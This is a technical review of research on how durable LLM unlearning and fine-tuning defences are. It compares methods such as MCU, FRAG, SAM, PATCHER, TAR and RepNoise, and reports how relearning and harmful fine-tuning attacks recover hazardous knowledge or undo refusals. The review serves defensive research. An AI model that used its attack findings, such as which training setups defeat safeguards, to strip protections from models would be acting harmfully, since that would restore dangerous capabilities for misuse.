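$$\text{Recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\ v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\ v_k\rangle}$$

The recovery ratio is 1 if relearning fully reverses the change made by unlearning and 0 if it reverses none of it. Suppose a vector starts at $(10, 1)$, with the dominant coordinate first and the minor one second. Unlearning moves it to $(2, -1)$, and relearning moves it to $(9.2, -0.8)$. The dominant coordinate recovers 7.2 of the 8 units it lost, a ratio of 0.9, and the minor one recovers 0.2 of 2, a ratio of 0.1.

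The real measurements had the same pattern. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. The changes to minor components were smaller but more resistant to relearning. NPO, RMU and three other unlearning methods had similar results.

The explanation is that dominant components carry what many examples have in common, such as topic and grammar, while minor components carry details of individual examples. When an attacker trains on a batch of examples, their gradients agree about the shared directions and the updates add up. Along minor directions the gradients differ from one example to the next and largely cancel. A simplified analysis gives the recovery after $T$ steps as

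$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

This analysis assumes that small weight changes affect the hidden states linearly and that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. The second assumption is reasonable if the attacker holds part of the forget set, but less clearly so if they have only unrelated text.

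### Unlearning along the minor components

The method that follows from this analysis, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of a vector before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

The first direction removed, $v_0$, is the average of all the vectors, and the others are the leading principal components. Changes along these directions then don't reduce the loss, so training has to change something else.

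MCU is an addition to other unlearning methods. The researchers combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward outputs to stop pointing in their original direction on hazardous text. They also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. Their attack followed Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on four fifths of the forget set and testing on the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on the held-out WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25. SAM, a rival addition, optimizes for forgetting that survives small changes to the weights.

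| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
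| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The original model scored 57.6% on the cyber questions and 64.0% on biology, so RMU with MCU alone lost most of its effect on the cyber questions. MCU helps much more when used with CIR, probably because MCU controls only which directions lower the loss, and the resulting weight updates can still change the dominant components. CIR filters the updates themselves. SAM did better than MCU on the cyber questions and worse on biology.

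The paper emphasises the gap between accuracy before and after the relearning attack. On the cyber questions, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut this gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that improvement comes from higher accuracy before the attack. The version without MCU started at 20.2%, below chance, which may mean that it could still identify the right answers but selected others. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, between versions with almost the same accuracy before the attack. There, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cyber and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

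The best evidence for the explanation comes from varying which directions MCU removes. After relearning, cyber accuracy was 31.6% when MCU had removed the 32 dominant directions, 36.9% when it had removed the next 32, and 37.6% when it had removed 32 random ones. Accuracy was 37.2% without MCU, so removing directions helped only when they were the dominant ones. General ability hardly changed in any version, and the standard one scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

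### Which weights changed

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that an unlearning update lasts if it changes weights that matter for the forgotten material and leaves alone those that matter for everything else. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ contains the activation of input channel $j$ as a factor. If that activation is near zero on ordinary text, fine-tuning on such text hardly changes the weight, so an unlearning edit to it should survive.

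Their predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), measures this without running an attack. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical strength of channel $j$ on the forget set and on the retain set. Each weight gets two importance scores:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

If $D$ holds the squared change in each weight, the predictor is

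$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

Take an invented layer with two weights, both equal to 1. The first weight's channel has strength 2 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second weight's channel has the reverse. Then $F = (2, 0.5)$ and $R = (0.5, 2)$. Setting the first weight to zero gives $D = (1, 0)$, so

$$\text{FRAG} = \frac{2}{2.06} - \frac{0.5}{2.06} = 0.73$$

Setting the second weight to zero gives $-0.73$, and setting both to zero gives 0. The first two edits both move the weights by 1, so we can't tell them apart by distance. Ranking by distance also puts the third edit highest, at 1.41, even though that edit destroys the whole layer.

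Chen and colleagues tested the predictor on 30 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2, with 1 or 3 billion parameters. Each had unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. They fine-tuned each version for one epoch on forgotten and retained examples together, then measured the rise in extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete an answer from less of its beginning. They excluded models that unlearning had ruined. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and this rise. A good predictor's correlation should be close to $-1$, because higher scores should go with less recovery. FRP is a pruning method they designed on the same principle.

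| Models | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Both, without FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRAG's advantage may be smaller than reported. An appendix lists the distance, FRAG score and recovery of each 1-billion-parameter model. Ranking the models by the listed distances gives exactly the published $-0.56$, but ranking them by the listed FRAG scores gives $-0.70$ at best, however ties are broken. Without FRP, the listed scores give at best $-0.42$ for FRAG and $-0.36$ for distance. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

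FRAG is also poor at comparing methods that change almost every weight a little. All of them score close to zero, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. RMU had the highest average score of this group on both model sizes but recovered the most. FRAG does separate these methods well from pruning, which changes a few weights a lot.

### Durable forgetting and its price

FRP sets 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero, choosing those that score high on $F$ and low on $R$. On the smaller model, with a tenth of the authors forgotten, the attack raised extraction strength from 0.062 to 0.121 with FRP and from 0.056 to 0.701 with RMU. FRP damaged general utility more, leaving it at 0.408 compared with 0.577 for RMU. But when Chen and colleagues adjusted both methods to similar utility, extraction strength still rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much with RMU as with FRP.

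FRP slows relearning but does not prevent it. After ten epochs of the same attack, extraction strength reached 0.752 with FRP and 0.999 with RMU. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors reached 0.365, because the attack data contained the answers and the model could learn some of them from it.

Relearning also depends heavily on the attacker's choice of data, so testing with one weak attack can overstate a method's resistance. With RMU on the larger Llama model, extraction strength rose by 0.07 after training on retained examples, 0.09 after training on forgotten ones, and 0.70 after training on both. The combined run had more training steps, which may explain part of the difference. The result may still help explain why RMU models barely relearned in Tan and colleagues' test of Geometric Unlearning, where the attack used only forgotten examples.

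Training on retained data alone is sometimes enough to make a model relearn, as with the image classifiers. Zephyr scored 44.6% on the WMDP cyber questions before RMU and 27.0% after it. One epoch of training on retained text brought the score back to 42.4%.

### The disagreement over distance

Chen and colleagues present their work as a correction to Siddiqui and colleagues, and one of their controls shows why distance alone can mislead. They added random noise to every feed-forward weight of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the model almost as far from the original as FRP did (404 compared with 443). The noisy model still answered 56.2% of the cyber questions correctly, down from 58.3%, so it had forgotten almost nothing. It would seem nearly as robust as FRP if judged by distance, but its FRAG score was less than a twentieth of FRP's.

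This is a good reason not to use distance as a test of unlearning, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The networks in the image study did lose accuracy on the forgotten pictures, and the question was which of them would regain it. A comparison of two methods on the larger Llama model is more relevant, because it shows that a model's weights can move much further and the model can still recover more. An older pruning method moved the weights by 192 and the model's extraction strength rose by 0.257, compared with 1.5 and 0.198 for NPO.

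Linear mode connectivity worked less well. Among the usable Llama models, only those from the older pruning method showed any barrier, so the measurement could not be used to rank the others.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that changing a model too much can make its forgetting permanent by breaking the model. They made Yi-6B unlearn 100 sets of data one after another by gradient ascent. At a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forgotten data and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retained data, but relearning restored them to 80.0% and 65.0%. At six times that learning rate, both fell to zero and relearning raised them only to about 2%. The model's hidden states kept most of their structure in the reversible cases and drifted a long way in the irreversible ones.

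The MCU results suggest that durable forgetting doesn't always need such drastic changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* doesn't report how far the weights moved, but its most durable models kept nearly all their general ability. Its explanation is also compatible with FRAG's. In both, relearning easily reverses changes to parts the model uses heavily on the attacker's data, whether directions in the hidden states or individual weights. Nobody has compared the two predictors on the same models. FRAG's explanation also becomes weaker when the attacker has forgotten data as well, because those data activate the edited channels again.

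### Consequences for safety anchors

None of these studies tested a safety anchor, so their implications for anchors are inferences. The most general inference is that a hidden state can be close to a safe reference while the knowledge remains easy to recover. An anchor loss measures how close the state is to that reference, not whether the weights that hold the knowledge have changed or whether any such change will last.

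For example, Ling and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified version of RA², that each step towards the anchors brings a forgotten state closer to nearby states from ordinary text, up to an error that depends on how well the anchors represent those states. This supports their claim about harmless questions, but it does not cover what happens when somebody trains the model again.

Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that methods which act on outputs or hidden states, without constraining the weights, should be poor at resisting relearning. This casts doubt on JPU, LUNAR, Geometric Unlearning and RA². In the TOFU experiments, models unlearned with RMU, which also pulls hidden states towards a target, recovered more knowledge than those unlearned with any other usable method. A safe target changes how the model behaves before an attack, but there is no obvious reason it would make the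 knowledge harder to recover.

The image study also included TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, with a term that keeps hidden states close to those of a frozen, already unlearned network. It added no resistance to relearning. This is only weak evidence about anchors, because the term is meant to stop the network from collapsing.

Compressing an unlearned model's weights is little help in predicting whether it will relearn. LUNAR and RA² both kept their effect at lower precision, but so did the image classifiers, which then relearned the forgotten images after fine-tuning.

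An anchor method that moves every state in the same direction, as LUNAR does, may be especially easy to reverse. If an attacker trains on a few forgotten facts, every example pushes against the same shift, so the updates should add up, and a weight change that cancels the shift for those facts could cancel it for the others. A result from the MCU experiments is consistent with this. Leaving the average vector in raised relearned biology accuracy from 26.4% to 35.4%, which was worse than not using MCU at all, but it made no difference on the cyber questions.

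There are two reasons for caution about this inference. First, LUNAR's vector may lie mostly outside the dominant components, because those components describe how forgotten states differ from one another, while the vector points from those states to the region where the model declines to answer. Second, Shen and colleagues found that subtracting the vector didn't bring the answers back. But subtraction applies one fixed correction, while fine-tuning can keep adjusting the weights until the answers are right.

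The layer that unlearning targets may also matter. Xu and colleagues argue that small weight changes near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving the features in its earlier layers intact, which makes the forgetting easy to undo. Geometric Unlearning applies its losses only in the last layer or two, so it might have this weakness.

If these inferences are right, using an anchor to make a model refuse whatever the topic conflicts with making it resist relearning. The anchor relies on a feature shared across many prompts, and relearning seems to restore shared features most easily. MCU's changes last longer because they differ from example to example, but there is no reason to expect the later layers to turn such changes into a clear "I don't know". Measuring the recovery ratio along LUNAR's vector after a relearning attack would test this directly.

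## Fifteen defences and a longer attack: does the protection last?

A developer testing a defence against fine-tuning must eventually stop the test attack, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and ran a longer attack on six of them. None of the six uses a stored safe hidden state, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about safety anchors.

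### A broader meaning of "anchoring"

Someone who fine-tunes a model for harmful purposes wants it to comply with harmful requests and still be good at everything else. Zloczower and colleagues use "anchoring" for any defence meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and "self-destruction" for defences meant to make the model useless once somebody has trained it to be harmful.

Twelve of the fifteen defences count as anchoring in this sense, and most have no safe reference state. LoX, for example, amplifies the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced. The other three are self-destruction methods. One of them, SDD, trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later training on harmful answers should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

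### Four loss templates and the attackers they assume

The survey also sorts the defences into four templates by how their training objectives represent a future attacker. All four include an ordinary alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well.

The first template prepares for an attacker who changes the model only slightly. The developer minimises

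$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in S}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the most damaging change within a limited set $S$, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ rises when the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. Vaccine applies such changes to hidden states. VAA applies them to weights and gives extra attention to the alignment examples on which the model is doing worst.

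In the second template, the developer makes harmful answers less likely and removes useful structure from the model's hidden states for harmful text. RepNoise, much like RMU, does this by pushing those states towards random noise. The template assumes the attacker depends on the representations the model had at release, although further training can build new ones.

The third template simulates an attack during the defence's own training:

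$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

$R$ penalises whatever the developer doesn't want in the attacked model $\theta'$. Booster takes one harmful training step and penalises the progress that step makes. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, also takes one step, then trains the resulting model to output an error token in ordinary conversation. TAR simulates many steps. These methods assume that a real attacker will train in roughly the same way as the simulated one and for about as long.

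The last template ties progress on harmful tasks to a loss of general ability. SEAM, for example, trains the gradients for harmful and harmless data to point in opposite directions, so a step that improves the model's performance on one worsens it on the other. This assumes the gradients will stay opposed as the weights move away from their released values.

An invented example shows why a short test can mislead. Suppose an attacker's path starts on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss, one unit long with a slope of 0.01, and the slope beyond it is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves 0.001 per step on the flat stretch and 0.05 per step after it. If a test ended after 500 steps, the harmful loss would have fallen by only 0.005. The attacker would leave the flat stretch at step 1,000, and 40 steps later the loss would have fallen by about 1. Common optimisers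 such as AdamW enlarge small gradients, so they would probably cross the flat stretch sooner.

Zloczower and colleagues say that not every anchoring defence works by creating a flat stretch. They argue more generally that each defence protects the model against a limited attacker, and that nobody enforces this limit after release. They predict that the protection will wear off as training continues.

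### Seventy-two attacks

To test this, they applied six defences to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The six (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and sharpness-aware unlearning) cover every template except the second. They then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three epochs, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. For comparison, they attacked the four undefended models in the same way.

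They measured each model at 21 points during training. A judge model scored its answers to 1,000 other BeaverTails requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as useful as possible to someone with harmful aims), and harmfulness was the average score. Capability was average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four general benchmarks.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, with an average increase of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. An increase in every run is not very surprising, because the attack trains directly on harmful answers and even a tiny increase counts. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three epochs. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

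Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. The delay seems to have been short, because in most runs harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model.

The results for capability varied more. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness after the attack | Capability at release | Capability after the attack |
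|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

With Vaccine on Llama-2, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and also improved capability, perhaps because the training reversed some of the damage the defence had done. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training destroy the model, but on Zephyr capability fell by only 0.073 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

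VAA on Qwen3 came closer to denying the attacker a useful model. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, by which time capability had fallen to 0.255. Most of the capability test consists of four-option questions, on which guessing would score about 0.25, so the model had lost nearly all the ability the test measures.

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model's capability was only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. The judge scores how useful an answer is to someone with harmful aims, so a model that struggles to answer anything well will score as less harmful. Some of VAA's apparent resistance may therefore come from general damage to the model, and few developers would want to release a model that had lost this much ability.

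The experiment has several limits, most of which Zloczower and colleagues state themselves. Each run used one random seed, and all of them used the same dataset and training objective. They varied the length of training but not the number of distinct examples available to the attacker. They used the capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, so those questions aren't an independent test. For Booster and CTRAP, they took the last saved version without this selection, which may have disadvantaged both.

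These limits weaken the successful result more than the failures, because one successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but a defence that survives it may still fail against the next. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that three epochs is a finite budget and that VAA on Zephyr might not survive a longer attack.

### Two defences that depended on the test settings

In an earlier study, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed that the details of a test can easily change its conclusion, even when the attack is no longer than the original. They retested the published versions of RepNoise and TAR. The RepNoise paper had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so Qi and colleagues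 shuffled them and repeated the attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

TAR had a similar problem. Its developers used it to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Llama-3-8B and claimed it could resist as many as 5,000 training steps. The TAR paper reported accuracy on WMDP's biology questions that was close to guessing after two attacks and about 45% after a third. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy. The published figures fell within the range they found, so they weren't wrong, but a single run had made the defence look much safer than it was.

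Changing the training software or the learning-rate schedule also made attacks more reliable. TAR's resistance seemed to depend on training becoming unstable in its first few steps, and it mostly disappeared in runs that stayed stable. An attacker doesn't need to train for longer if a different set-up avoids this instability.

Averages can hide such failures. The TAR paper's main result was a mean over 28 attacks, most of them variations on one method. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the defence, so the most effective attacks had little influence on the mean. A developer who worries about a determined attacker should report the worst result. Qi and colleagues compare testing a defence to rating a safe against burglary, where the rating certifies that the safe resists a particular set of tools for a stated time, such as 15 minutes. A defence can be useful in the same way if its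 developer states which attacks it resists and for how long.

They also found that both models recovered after training on harmless data. A hundred harmless examples brought back much of RepNoise's harmful behaviour, and TAR recovered most of its hazardous knowledge after training on its own retain set. An early version of TAR showed such knowledge without any further training. It scored near 25% in the standard test but above 45% when the same questions came in the model's usual chat format and a person or another model read the answers. Accuracy measured before an attack can therefore overstate how much a model has forgotten.

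### Sharpness-aware unlearning

One of the six defences in the continued-training experiment began as an unlearning method. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small, hostile change to the weights and train the model so that its forgetting survives the worst such change:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

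This is an application of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that people originally used to help models generalise. For small changes, the worst $\delta$ points along the gradient of the forget loss, so the first term is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|$$

Training therefore moves towards weights where the forget loss is both low and flat. Suppose that one set of weights has a forget loss of 1.00 and a gradient of length 20, and another has a loss of 1.10 and a gradient of length 2. With $\rho = 0.01$, the value that Fan and colleagues use, adding $\rho$ times the gradient length to the loss gives 1.20 for the first set and 1.12 for the second. The second set is therefore better under SAM, although the first would be better under ordinary unlearning.

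They added SAM to NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, and trained Zephyr to unlearn hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned the model on a few examples from the forget set. The table shows its percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where lower is better. The original model scores about 64, and guessing would score 25.

| Relearning attack | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
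| 20 examples, 1 epoch | 43 | 30 |
| 40 examples, 1 epoch | 61 | 50 |
| 60 examples, 1 epoch | 63 | 55 |
| 20 examples, 2 epochs | 60 | 37 |
| 20 examples, 3 epochs | 63 | 41 |

SAM helped in every case. It also helped when the relearning data were news stories, maths problems or film reviews, and it preserved the forgetting under a jailbreak that weakened plain NPO. Four other ways of flattening the loss also gave some protection, but none beat SAM against the attacks in the table.

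But even these small attacks weakened the protection. With 60 examples, the model recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy it had lost. Adding new examples undermined SAM more than repeating the same 20 did, which suggests that training longer on a small dataset is a weak substitute for attacking with more data. Both versions had also lost a lot of general ability, scoring 44% and 42% on MMLU, compared with 58% for the original Zephyr.

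The size of $\rho$ helps explain why this protection might not last. With $\rho$ set to 0.01, SAM prepares the model for weight changes of that length, but in Lu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on film reviews moved another model's weights by more than 2. Increasing $\rho$ is not a simple fix, because Fan and colleagues found that a value of 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself.

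The poor results in the continued-training experiment don't directly contradict these findings, because Zloczower and colleagues tested the method on a different task. They replaced the hazardous biology with harmful BeaverTails answers and trained only small LoRA matrices. On Zephyr, their version was also more harmful at release than the other defended models. The experiment therefore shows that SAM did not keep these models refusing, but it did not test how well SAM would suppress hazardous knowledge over the same amount of training.

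### What a fixed budget hides

The attack budgets in these tests differ greatly. For each attack, the table multiplies the number of harmful or forgotten examples by the number of epochs to give the total number of times the model trained on one. PATCHER is a newer defence that simulates longer attacks.

| Test | Distinct examples | Total times trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware unlearning, original tests on WMDP | 20 to 60 | 20 to 60 |
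| PATCHER, standard test | 200 | 1,600 |
| SBR, most of the main experiments | 100 | 2,000 |
| Continued-training experiment | 9,000 | 27,000 |

The totals are a rough guide, since the tests also differ in learning rate, model and the amount of ordinary data mixed in. Still, a defence that survives an attack near the top of the table might not survive the one at the bottom.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its length and checking that doubling the length doesn't increase success, a method from earlier research on adversarial attacks. If success is still rising at the last measurement, the test stopped too early. They also recommend measuring capability throughout and running the same attack on an undefended model. Without that comparison, a low score might only mean that the attack was weak.

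This advice covers one dimension of an attacker's budget. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also varied the type of attack. It tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for effective settings for each combination of model and attack. The defences that developers apply before release largely failed.

A developer can also prepare for a stronger attacker. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates an attack of 300 steps, records how the attack changed the weights, and trains the model to behave safely even with that change added. It reuses the same change for up to 1,000 training steps, which limits the computation to about twice that of ordinary safety training.

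The researchers tested PATCHER on a small Qwen model with a 2,000-step attack that could change every weight. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2% with PATCHER, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training, 57.4% with Booster, 72.6% with Vaccine and 91.2% with TAR. So a defence can keep some of its effect well beyond the length of the attack it simulates, which is more encouraging than the survey's argument might suggest.

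However, the improvement from simulating longer attacks levelled off after about 300 steps, and the protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The protection also depended on where the attack examples came from. With examples from a different collection, Toxic-DPO, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time against PATCHER and 76.1% against ordinary safety training. Nobody has yet tested PATCHER against the longer attack on 9,000 examples.

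### What carries over to safety anchors

Zloczower and colleagues tested neither JPU nor SBR, and their results apply to the two in different ways.

JPU's training ends before release, so it is in the same position as the six defences, or arguably a worse one, because those defences are at least designed to account for an attacker who changes the weights. JPU's training simulates only attackers who write prompts, and Wang and colleagues' objective does not measure whether hidden states would stay near the safe average after more training. The anchor loss could in principle replace $R$ in the third template, training the model to keep its hidden states near the safe average even after a simulated attack. PATCHER's results make this worth testing.

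The failures of RepNoise and TAR are also relevant, because both methods train hidden states on harmful text towards a chosen target. Their targets are random, but a safe target would not obviously be harder to undo. Fan and colleagues found that RMU resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM, even when RMU also used SAM. They suggest that this is because RMU changes only three layers, while an attacker can train the whole model. This raises the same concern about LUNAR, which usually changes a single matrix, and RA², which changes four.

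The survey's main argument does not apply to SBR as long as a company runs the training, because SBR's penalty is active at every step. But the survey covers only the parts of a defence that a developer can add before release, and SBR has none. The undefended Llama-3.1 therefore shows what harmful training could do to a downloaded model.

A company that hosts the training can also limit its length, so a fixed budget is a more reasonable assumption for SBR than for open weights. The limit would have to cover all of a customer's jobs combined, since a customer might fine-tune the same model several times. The company should also keep using the hidden states of the original aligned model as anchors. If it recorded new anchors before each job, each job could add a little drift that would become part of the safe reference for the next.

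JPU still lacks these tests:

- harmful fine-tuning, with harmfulness and capability measured throughout and the original Llama model attacked in the same way;
- relearning on forgotten material and on harmless data;
- repeated runs with different seeds, with LoRA and with all weights trainable, reporting the worst result;
- the same attacks on a version without the anchor loss, to show whether the anchor makes the protection last longer;
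- jailbreaks that don't share their style or requests with its training data.

SBR needs a different set, all but one of them with the penalty in place:

- thousands of distinct harmful examples, since Lu and colleagues used at most 300 in their main tests and their 50-epoch run made training longer without adding data;
- training of all the weights except the output matrix, since their experiments used LoRA;
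- several fine-tuning jobs in a row on the same model;
- repeated runs of the main comparison, which gives one figure for each setting and no measure of how much it varies;
- harmful data designed to leave the first token of a refusal unchanged;
- further training without the penalty, to find out whether any protection remains once a customer has the weights.
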